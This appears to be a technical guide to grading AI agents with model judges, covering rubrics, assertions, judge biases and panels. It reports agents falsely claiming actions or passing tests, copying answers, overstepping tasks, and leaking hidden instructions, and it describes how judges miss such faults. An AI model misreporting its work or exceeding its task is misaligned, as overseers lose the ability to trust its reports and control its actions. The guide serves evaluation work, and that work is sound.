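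One objection is that using a judge to read transcripts brings back the problems of automated grading and costs money that could pay for more trials. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people learn more from reading a few transcripts closely than from running extra trials. The table partly supports this reply, because the judges found nearly all the flawed tasks, though many of their flags were wrong. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that make tools for reading transcripts.

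### Linking behaviour to success

Finding a behaviour in failed trials does not show that it caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues' third principle is to check labels against human ones, and their fourth is to compare how often a label occurs in failed and successful trials before using it to explain anything. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports the figures needed for this comparison. Its team used GPT-5, through a search tool called Docent, to read 2,184 transcripts (the count is from Kirgis, 2025, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*). The analysis of failures covers 1,634 of these transcripts, from three benchmarks. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for failed trials and the second for successful ones. On SciCode, where agents write scientific programs, success means passing at least one part of a task.

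| Label | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment blocked the agent | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |
| The agent broke an instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
| A tool call failed | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |

Almost every trial on SciCode and CORE-Bench had a failed tool call, so a count of tool errors would not explain why some trials failed. Agents that recovered from an error succeeded about 1.5 to 3 times as often as the rest.

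Obstacles in the environment look far more important, especially on AssistantBench, but the gap there between 56% and 2% follows largely from how the label was defined. The definition required that the agent had given no final answer, and an agent without an answer can hardly succeed. The gap on CORE-Bench is better evidence that the environment hindered agents, because the label there covered problems such as software that would not install.

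Agents that double-checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. In the talk, Kirgis says they were nearly twice as likely to succeed, which matches only the highest of the three results. An agent can double-check an answer only once it has one, so the agents that double-checked may already have been closer to success. An experiment in which only some agents are told to check their answers would measure the effect of checking.

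The team reviewed 116 of the flags by hand and found that 87% to 100% were right, depending on the benchmark. It did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in full. The true rates could therefore be higher than those in the table.

The search also turned up a fault in an agent that the team had already paid to run. The agent used a wrapper from the official τ-bench code, and some of the worked examples in the wrapper's prompt were actual tasks from the benchmark. The team dropped the agent's results from the leaderboard.

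### When the route is part of success

Some evaluators argue that only the result matters, and that an agent which succeeds in an unexpected way has still shown ability. Anthropic's warning about fixed sequences of tool calls lends some support to this view. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks, and suggests asking a judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

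Other studies find that agents often commit serious violations even when they get good results. *Beyond Task Completion* had GPT-5 check whether agents in τ-bench followed the policy and told customers the truth, among other conditions. In 27–78% of the trials that the benchmark passed, depending on the model and domain, the agent broke at least one condition. When a trial had to meet every condition, the probability of succeeding in all four trials of a task fell to 2–24%. GPT-5 may have reported some of those violations by mistake. *MANTRA* (2026) checked in detail whether agents followed procedure on 285 tasks, and none of the six models it tested reached very high compliance.

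Grading an agent's steps can also penalise harmless choices. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions about an agent's steps and had a judge answer them. One task asked for the points won by all drivers over 28 in a particular Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance, because it added up the five drivers' points without using the code tool. GPT-4.1 mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. The judge's answers matched people's 94–99% of the time, which shows that it could apply the checklist but doesn't show whether the checklist covered the right things.

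Evaluators can usually decide whether to grade a step by imagining that the agent skipped it but the outcome was otherwise right. If the trial would still count as a failure, the step should be graded. This is usually because the step protects someone or because it demonstrates the ability the task is supposed to measure, such as running a paper's code. An identity check, for example, protects customers from thieves, so refunding an unverified caller is a failure even if the caller happens to be the customer, because the next caller may be a thief. In either case, the agent's instructions must state the requirement.

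| Step the agent skipped | Would the trial still be a failure? | How to grade the step |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying identity before a refund | Yes, the shop's policy protects customers | Code check; failing it fails the trial |
| Running the code on CORE-Bench | Yes, the task measures whether the agent can reproduce results | Code or a judge; a shortcut earns no credit |
| Reading the returns policy before looking up the customer | No | No check |
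| Using the code tool to add five numbers | No, unless a rule requires it | Check the sum |
| Choosing the shortest of several search strategies | No, but longer ones cost more | Track turns and tokens |

Where a step is required, the check should enforce only the necessary relation between events. Anthropic's sketch of a refund task lists the calls that the agent must make, but it doesn't state their order, so as written it could accept an agent that refunds first and verifies afterwards. For the kettle shop, this code requires a successful verification before the agent opens an order or issues a refund:

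```python
verified = set()
for call in transcript.tool_calls:
    if call.tool == "verify_identity" and call.result == "match":
        verified.add(call.customer_id)
    if call.tool in ["open_order", "issue_refund"]:
        assert call.customer_id in verified
```

The agent can search, read the policy or ask questions at any point without affecting its grade. The code checks whether each verification succeeded, so a failed attempt doesn't count. It also compares customer IDs, so the agent can't pass by verifying one customer and opening another's order.

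### Faults that judges miss

A judge has to check the parts of the route that code can't, and what it catches depends heavily on what it reads. *trajectory-judge* measured this with a simulated support desk, using a script to produce correct runs and then planting one fault in each of 300 copies. In 175 of these the fault was silent, meaning the customer's case still ended with the right refund or referral. For example, the agent might issue the correct refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

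The judge, a small model called Qwen 2.5 14B, first read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 45% of the silent faults but also 33% of the correct runs. To check whether the judge was detecting faults or just tended to flag runs, the author compared each faulty run with the correct run it was made from. The judge flagged the faulty version only 4.8 percentage points more often, so almost all of the 45% were false alarms that happened to land on faulty runs. A test of a judge on planted faults should therefore include the clean originals.

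When the same model read every step with instructions to check each one, it flagged 77% of the silent faults and none of the 100 correct runs. All the silent faults it missed were false promises in the final reply. In one, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the tool results. The judge passed the trial after confirming that each step followed the procedure. A separate rubric item for whether the tool results support the reply might catch these faults, although the study did not test one.

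Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. When a model controlled the support agent for 60 trials, a rule-based checker flagged 13 trials, and the judge that read every step flagged 6 of those. These results come from a single small model and one simulated support desk, and a larger judge might do better.

Long transcripts are also a problem because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. One transcript in Gritta and colleagues' study reached 750,000 tokens. The AI Security Institute got more reliable labels by scanning single messages than by scanning whole transcripts. But a judge that reads one message at a time can't detect that the agent promised a refund in one message and denied it in another. Evaluators can check single messages for signs such as a refusal, and longer stretches for contradictions and skipped steps.

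Dubois and colleagues list how transcript length affects accuracy as an open question. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it grades, so rates measured on one agent don't necessarily apply to another. A scanner validated on short trials therefore needs a new check before it is used on long ones.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not show what determined the agent's actions. Some transcripts also contain little reasoning. Two models in the Institute's study hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the evaluators had set it to high. A written plan to copy an answer is a good reason to examine what the agent did next, but an agent can also copy without writing down a plan. Evaluators can get better evidence from the agent's actions, by checking whether it opened the page with the answers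 and whether it still succeeds when they block that page and rerun the task.

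## Model judges with rubrics and natural-language assertions

Building a judge means deciding what evidence it receives, what question it answers and what form its verdict takes. In the second kettle task, for example, the agent refuses a customer's late refund request. Code has confirmed that the agent verified her identity and changed nothing in the database. The judge still has to check whether the agent gave her the true reason for refusing.

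### One judge, one statement

This prompt would put that question to a judge. The evaluation software fills in the parts in curly brackets.

```
Decide whether one statement about a customer-service trial is true.

STATEMENT
The agent told the customer that it could not refund the kettle
because more than 30 days had passed since delivery.

EVIDENCE
Request: refund for order 5521, a $64 kettle delivered 47 days ago
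Policy: {the clause on returns}
Database changes: none
Transcript: {numbered messages, tool calls and tool results}

A model judge should assess only the statement it is given, not the agent's work as a whole. It should accept any wording with the same meaning, but treat numbers and dates strictly. It should not count a plan or promise to act as evidence that the agent acted. If it lacks the evidence to decide, it should answer "unknown".

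ANSWER
evidence: numbers of the messages or results that settle it
reason: one or two sentences
verdict: pass, fail or unknown
```

The policy clause gives the judge the correct limit. One clause is probably safer here than the full policy, since the strictest judge in Im's study, which had the full policy and a broad question, marked most of the good trials as failures. With the list of database changes, the judge doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. If the task has a reference answer, it belongs in the evidence too.

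Rules 2 and 3 follow the instructions that Peng, Qi and colleagues gave to human annotators in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). People and models need much the same guidance, because both have to decide how literally to read a criterion.

The judge writes its reason before its verdict because models generate text in order, and a reason written after the verdict can only justify it. This order matters less for models that reason before they answer.

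A judge's written reasons also help readers interpret its grades. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026), judges wrote a review of each coding trial and pointed to the evidence. Kimi K2.6 came last on the leaderboard, with a score of 0.24 out of 1 for tool use. The reviews showed the same malformed tool arguments in nearly every trial. The team traced these to a fault at the service hosting the model, whereas the score alone would have suggested that the model was weak.

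### Rewriting "handled the customer well"

"The agent handled the customer well" is a poor criterion because one judge may read it as being polite and another as solving the problem. For the first kettle task, where the refund is due, an evaluator could replace it with these assertions:

| Assertion | Evidence | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acknowledged the customer's annoyance in its first two replies | The agent's first two messages | It asks for an order number and never mentions the complaint |
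| The agent told the customer that $64 would go back to the original card | Agent's messages, result of the refund call | "Your refund is on its way", with no amount |
| The agent gave the arrival time stated in the policy | Agent's messages, clause on refunds | It promises the money tomorrow when the policy says five working days |
| The agent did not ask for details the customer had already given | All messages, in order | It asks for the order number twice |
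| Every action the agent said it had completed has a successful tool result | Agent's messages, tool results, database changes | It says it emailed a receipt, but made no such call |

An assertion can sometimes name the evidence the judge should use. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund task, the judge checks that the agent's response is grounded in the results of the tool that fetches the policy. The judge can look up those results, but if the assertion were only "the response was accurate", it would have to decide what to compare the response with.

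Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria from existing evaluations to see which ones a judge could answer. They removed criteria that depended on a preference, needed information outside the materials or combined several independent conditions. One criterion required an agent to use "the most up-to-date information", which nobody can check unless the task specifies a date or a source.

Some criteria apply only under a condition, such as "The agent offers a manager if the customer asks for one." Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, when it judged coding agents, often treated such criteria as unconditional and failed the agent even though the condition had never arisen. The assertion should therefore state that the agent passes in that case, or the judge should have a "not applicable" verdict.

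An agent could satisfy all five assertions and still be tiresome to deal with. One way to catch this is to also ask a broad question and report the answer separately. When a trial passes every assertion but does badly on the broad question, someone can read the transcript and add the missing assertion.

### Assertions, scales, weighted rubrics and pairs

| Form | What the judge returns | When it fits | Main drawback |
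|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | Pass or fail for each statement | The evaluator can state the requirements in advance | Misses qualities that nobody wrote down |
| Graded scale | One of several described levels | Quality varies by degree, as with the clarity of a report | The levels need definitions and calibration |
| Weighted rubric | A verdict on each criterion, which code combines by weight | The work has many parts and deserves partial credit | A high total can hide a serious failure |
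| Pairwise comparison | The better of two trials, or a tie | The evaluator wants to compare two versions of an agent | Both trials may be unacceptable |

A scale needs a description of each level. Podivilov and colleagues used only three levels for avoidable mistakes: 0 for miserable, 0.5 for tolerable and 1 for actually good. On a ten-point scale without descriptions, each judge would have to decide how a 6 differs from a 7. For the clarity of the kettle refusal, 0 could mean that the customer would not know the decision, 0.5 that she would know the decision but not the reason, and 1 that she would know both. These descriptions combine two assertions, that she would know the decision and that she would know the reason, which would be easier to grade separately.

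Weights let some criteria count for more than others. If the five assertions in the refund table had equal weights, an agent that falsely claimed to have sent a receipt could still score 80%. An agent that breaks such an important requirement should fail the trial, whatever its total score.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't need an absolute standard, so it can detect small differences between two versions of an agent. Podivilov and colleagues gave their judge both transcripts and separate reviews of each, and had it compare the agents on one dimension at a time. They use these comparisons to check new versions of their own agent for faults. In one weekly run, a bug crashed an agent that was calling several tools at once. The crash left little trace in the final answer, but the judge identified the error by name.

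A pairwise result can't show whether a product is ready for release, because two agents that fail in the same way tie. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as agents are added. Ten agents make 45 pairs for each task, which means 90 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### PaperBench's rubric tree

Weighted rubrics can become very large. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and its rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total. The researchers wrote each rubric with one of the replicated paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The agents never saw the rubrics.

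Each rubric is a tree. The top represents the whole replication, the branches represent the paper's main contributions, and the criteria are the leaves. The team kept splitting until an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. Leaves come in three types, and the judge sees different files for each:

- *Code development*: whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. The judge sees the code but no results.
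- *Execution*: whether a particular step ran. The judge sees the code and the log of the run.
- *Result match*: whether the results agree with the paper's. The judge sees the log and the output files, but not the source code.

The score of each branch is the average of the scores below it, weighted by importance rather than difficulty. Suppose one contribution has a code leaf and an execution leaf, each with weight 1, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent that writes and runs the code but gets the wrong result scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 50%, on that contribution. If this contribution has weight 3 and the agent fully replicates another with weight 1, the total is (3 × 50 + 1 × 100) / 4, or 62.5%.

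Before grading, the team copies the agent's code to a fresh machine and runs it there. This separates results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed into a file.

The judge then grades one leaf at a time. It receives the paper, the full rubric, the leaf's requirement and the submission. Submissions are often too long for the model to read at once, so the judge first ranks the files by relevance and keeps the top ten, which means it can miss evidence in lower-ranked files. Some papers also have notes, given only to the judge, with reference information to make grading more accurate.

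The team tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of true passes it found. Random guessing scored 0.49. A higher price did not guarantee a better judge. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at about $66 per submission, while GPT-4o cost $120 and scored 0.73. The cheapest model, GPT-4o mini, cost $8 and scored 0.59. All of these models are now old.

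Grading an average of 416 leaves cost $66, or about 16 cents per verdict, while experts needed tens of hours per paper. Random errors on single leaves largely cancel out across that many leaves, but a judge that is consistently too lenient about one type of leaf will still inflate the score.

One version of the benchmark grades only the rubric's code items, without running anything, which cuts the judge's cost to about $10. For the model o1, scores on this version and the full benchmark had a correlation of only 0.48, so code that looks right to a judge is weak evidence that the experiment works.

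### RuVerBench

PaperBench tested a judge on one kind of task. Peng and colleagues built a broader test, RuVerBench, with 1,615 items from research reports and 843 from the transcripts of coding agents. Each item has one piece of work, one criterion and a human label for whether the work meets it. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the coding transcripts average about 49,400.

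Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

In the coding part, agents met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a judge that always answered "pass" would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passed and the share of unmet criteria that it failed. A judge that always answered "pass" would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The scores below are averages over four categories of criteria.

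| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best model judges did almost as well as people on both parts of RuVerBench. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels came from their verdicts. Real rubrics are probably harder to judge, because RuVerBench excludes criteria that nobody could settle.

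Transcripts were harder to judge than reports, and the gap was much larger for small models. In the coding part, criteria about tool use were often hard to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.0 when judging whether the agent did what the user requested but 72.1 when judging tool use, which requires following calls and results through the whole transcript.

The researchers found two common errors. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence. In one case, the agent was not supposed to reveal its hidden instructions. It refused to disclose a password but quoted the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed it for refusing. Other times, a judge added a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a way to filter out copied code because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

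A judge's strictness also depended on the material. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding transcripts and lenient about reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse. An evaluator can't assume that a judge that was too lenient on one task will be lenient on another.

### Wording, batching and voting

Peng and colleagues tested three common changes to a judge's set-up, using six models and a fifth of the items. The coding part of this sample has about 170 items, each a criterion, and the agent failed to meet perhaps 30 of them, so differences of a few points may be chance.

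The researchers first added a sentence to the judge's prompt, either a strict version that told it to pass only explicit and complete evidence or a flexible version that told it to accept equivalent wording. On coding transcripts, the strict version raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible version lowered the scores of five of the six models. On reports, neither version changed any model's score by more than 4 points. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, although the large drop for Kimi, the strongest of the six, doesn't fit that pattern well. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether "be strict" will help a given judge, and so has to try both versions on labelled trials.

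Grading several criteria in one call had a much larger effect. It saves money, because grading ten criteria separately means reading the transcript ten times, which takes almost 500,000 tokens for an average coding transcript. But with only two criteria per call, Kimi's score on coding transcripts fell by 20.0 points, and with five per call, GLM-5.1's fell by 35.4. A 35-point drop from a score in the 80s leaves a judge close to guessing. On reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

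Anthropic also recommends a separate judge for each dimension of a task. For short material, it is reasonable to save judge calls by grouping a few related criteria, if a check on labelled examples shows that the grades are no less accurate. For long transcripts, it is better to use fewer criteria or to send the judge only the part relevant to each criterion.

The third change was to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. On coding transcripts, three votes raised scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most models gained little after five. A short calculation shows why. If a judge gives the right verdict on a criterion with probability p, the majority of three votes is right with probability

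p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8 this is 0.896, an improvement. For p = 0.3 it is 0.216, so voting makes a judge wrong more often on criteria it tends to misread. GPT-OSS-120B did 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. The next section covers votes from different models, whose mistakes may differ.

### "Unknown" and judges that can look things up

A judge that must answer "pass" or "fail" has to guess when it can't see the evidence. Shi and colleagues' judge, for example, passed items about charts it never received. Anthropic suggests letting the judge return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information.

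The judge's prompt has to distinguish an omission by the agent from a truncated transcript. If the judge has the complete transcript and the agent never stated the refund amount, the assertion should fail, because an agent could otherwise avoid failures by leaving no evidence of its work. If the software cut the transcript off halfway, the verdict should be "unknown". The evaluator should count the unknowns for each criterion and never treat them as passes. If a third of trials return "unknown" on the same criterion, the judge's input is probably missing information needed for the verdict.

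RuVerBench doesn't show how well model judges flag items as undecidable, because only its human annotators had that option and the models had to choose between yes and no.

Alternatively, the judge can fetch the evidence itself, as SWEeper-Bench's grader does with a browser. A judge with read access to the refunds table could look for the $64 refund instead of inferring it from the conversation. But a judge with tools is itself an agent, and can search in the wrong place or stop too early. It should work on a copy of the environment so it can't alter the evidence other graders need. The evaluator should keep the judge's transcript too.

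### Judges that receive the expected steps

A judge's task is much easier if someone has already written down what a correct trial contains. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, converted the expected answers of two agent benchmarks into short *grading notes*, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". GPT-4.1 read the transcript and decided, in a separate call for each note, whether the agent had satisfied it. They ran the judge several times and used the majority verdict.

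The researchers compared these verdicts with human ones for four agents. Each kappa in the table comes from 27 to 42 notes.

| Agent's model | Airline tasks from τ²-bench | ToolSandbox (phone-assistant tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Chong and colleagues first present the 0.84 and 0.92 for GPT-5, but the full range is 0.60 to 0.94. They counted cases that the human raters could not decide as agreement, which raises all the figures. Agreement was lowest when GPT-4.1 judged an agent built on GPT-4.1. The judge may have favoured its own model, but the samples are too small to tell.

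These kappas are much higher than one would expect from Im's study, where judges often passed failed trials on the same airline benchmark. This is probably because Im's judges had to work out whether the agent had done the right thing, while Chong and colleagues' judge was given notes that already contained the answer and only had to find a specified action in the transcript.

The grades are only as reliable as the notes. If the expected answer rests on a disputed reading of the airline's policy, the judge and the human rater can agree that the agent satisfied a note that is wrong. For ToolSandbox, the researchers converted only the required events into notes and left out the forbidden ones, so the notes can't be used to detect a forbidden action.

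Repeated verdicts can also help explain inconsistent results. If the judge passes a note in three of five runs on the same transcript, either the evidence or the note is unclear, and someone should read both. If all five runs agree on each transcript but the verdict differs between trials, the agent's behavior probably varied.

### Instruction following across long logs

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for coding agents that overstep their task, for instance by editing unrelated files or installing packages nobody asked for. It used code for most checks and a model judge for four. To test the judges, three people labelled 200 trials, and the majority vote set each label. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each judge agreed with that label, with kappa in brackets.

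| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the required files and no others? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |

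The kappas only partly support the impression from the percentages that judges are good at local facts and poor at instruction following. Gemini 3 Flash was clearly good at checking which files the agent read. For that question, the judge had a list of the required files, and the researchers had adapted the prompt to how each agent's software records a read.

The results for the two questions about the environment and resources are harder to interpret because violations were rare. If people flagged one trial out of 200 and the judge flagged 14 others, the judge would have missed the only real violation but still agreed with people on 92.5% of trials. Kappa would be −0.01. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to this rarity, and they are probably right that the judges weren't guessing. But a sample with so few violations can't show that the judges detect them. Evaluators would need a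 sample with more violations, real or planted.

Instruction following was hard to grade partly because the judge had to trace everything the agent did through a long log and decide whether the combined result met the task. Do and colleagues found that most disagreements came from trials with exceptionally long logs. The prompt also asked for a single verdict on whether the agent had met every requirement. Asking about each requirement separately might help, as the results on batching suggest, but it would not shorten the log.

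### Biases and their remedies

**Order of presentation.** In a pairwise comparison, a judge may favour a trial because it comes first or second. Running each comparison in both orders corrects for this. Suppose agent B is better than agent A by d points, and the judge adds b points to whichever comes second. With B second, the judge scores B's advantage as d + b. With A second, it scores A's advantage as −d + b. Half the difference between the two scores is the real gap, d, and half their sum is the bias, b.

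Podivilov and colleagues ran this test on two pairs of agents. The bias was at most 0.04 on any dimension, while the strong and weak agents in the second pair differed by 0.37 to 0.51. These are averages, so comparisons that flipped in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Their judge also relied mainly on separate reviews of each trial, which may have reduced the bias. Swapping removes a constant bias but doubles the number of judge runs, so it is most worthwhile for small models and close contests. If only the winner matters, an evaluator can count a verdict that flips as a tie.

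A judge can give a longer answer a higher score even when it is no more thorough. Recent measurements of this bias on agents' work are scarce, but an evaluator can test a judge by padding some reports with repetition and grading them again. Any rise in the score is bias. Having the judge check assertions separately gives some protection, because padding doesn't make a false assertion true. A long list of required facts still rewards length, since a report can satisfy it by including everything. Adding criteria that penalize unsupported or irrelevant claims counteracts this. A word limit enforced by code is simpler, but it can fail a report that needed the space.

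**The judge's own model family.** Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same trials from agents built on those two models. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. Each judge chose its own family's agent in 18% of the comparisons, and each chose the other's in 5%. The imbalance was largest for how pleasant the agent was to work with, where each judge chose its own family's agent in all 11 disagreements. For compliance with instructions, this happened in 3 of 5 disagreements. On average, both judges still chose the GPT-5.5 agent more favorably.

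The usual remedy is to use a judge from a model family that isn't in the comparison. Such a judge can't favour its own family, but it may have other biases. Specific criteria probably help too, since much of the imbalance came from the vaguest dimension. Using one fixed judge for every agent, as the AgentLens leaderboard does with GPT-5.4, makes the scores comparable but doesn't remove any bias towards models from the judge's own family.

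**Trust in the agent's account.** Advani's and Lù's studies found judges that accepted false claims of success. One remedy is a prompt rule like that of Chong and colleagues, who instruct their judge to mark a note as incomplete if the agent only claimed to have called a tool or only planned to. They did not test the judge without this rule, so its separate effect is unknown.

Giving the judge the tool results has a clearer benefit, as trajectory-judge showed. The last assertion in the refund table has the judge compare each claimed action with those results. Stronger judges can make such comparisons without a special criterion. Podivilov and colleagues had their judge review 32 trials by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and it flagged unreliable checking or reporting in seven, including final reports in which the agent claimed all tests had passed when the log showed failures. The team did not count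 the false reports that the judge missed, and it has compared its judge with people only informally and on a small scale.

Text written by the agent can influence a judge in other ways too, so the safest evidence is evidence the agent did not write. PaperBench gets it by rerunning the agent's code on a clean machine, and a state check gets it by querying the database.

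## Using several judges

Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes from one judge average out its random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Correcting those requires a judge that doesn't share them. The value of a panel therefore depends on how much its members' mistakes differ, and in most measurements they overlap a good deal.

### Repeating a judge, mixing models and dividing the work

The simplest panel is one judge run several times, as Chong and colleagues did with their grading notes. Voting across the runs can change a grade only when the runs disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a judge three times on 100 trials by agents that operate phones. The verdict changed on six trials with GPT-5-mini as the judge and on four with Gemini 3 Flash. On the other trials, a vote would have given the same grade as a single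 run.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues argued for mixing models. Their panels of smaller models from different families beat single large judges on six datasets. Kohli points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average individual judge. A panel can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

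Evaluators also combine different judge models to reduce favouritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which covered 9 judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, so excluding the judge's own model from a comparison may not be enough. However, the effect is hard to find when judges answer narrow questions about agents. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) substituted a DeepSeek model whenever a judge would have graded models from its own company, and the share of "safe" verdicts changed by at most 2.0 percentage points. In Wang's study, a Qwen judge was if anything harsher on failed trials by a Qwen agent.

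Judges can also do different jobs. *ToolFailBench* (2026) uses a majority vote of a rule-based program and two language models to sort agents' mistakes with tools into types, such as skipping a tool or ignoring its result. If the vote is tied, the program's label stands. This is a good mixture because a program and a language model are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. But an equal vote lets the two models overrule the program on whether the agent called a tool at all. The program should decide that question alone, because it can read the answer directly from the transcript.

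Voting makes sense only among judges that answer the same question. If one judge checks an agent's explanation of a late refund and two others check its tone, two passes for tone should not outvote a fail for the explanation.

### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose an odd number n of judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

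Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. At p = 0.8, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, as with three repeated votes from one judge, and a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time.

If the judges always err on the same cases, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. Real panels fall between this and fully independent errors. The middle column below assumes that the judges behave as copies of one judge on a random half of the cases and err independently on the other half. This gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two judges' errors.

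| Judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 80.0% |

With half the errors shared, nine judges do slightly worse than three independent ones.

A standard formula from survey sampling expresses this as an *effective number* of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

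where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n, but correlated errors cancel less well, and the formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady. Nine judges at r = 0.5 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. However many judges join, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 in this case. The formula is exact for averages and only a guide for majority votes.

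To estimate r, an evaluator needs trials with trusted labels. Suppose two judges each grade 200 labelled trials, each is wrong on 40, and both are wrong on the same 20. Independent judges would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of trials, but these two are both wrong on 10%. For judges with the same error rate e, the correlation is

r = (share both got wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e)) = (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.375.

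Measuring how often the judges agree can't replace this calculation, because two judges can agree and both be wrong, for example when both believe an agent's false claim to have issued a refund.

### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli measured how much judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their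 errors were independent.

On three further datasets the best single judge beat the panel, by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating its error pattern statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and a majority vote of independent judges.

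Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but that ambiguity doesn't seem to fully explain the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

The same pattern appears in a much larger set of models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for who made each model. Replacing every member of a panel with a stronger model should reduce the number of errors, but the remaining errors may overlap more.

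Judges can share errors with the agent they grade as well as with each other. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. This second bias matters when someone grades a new agent with last year's judges and no reference answers.

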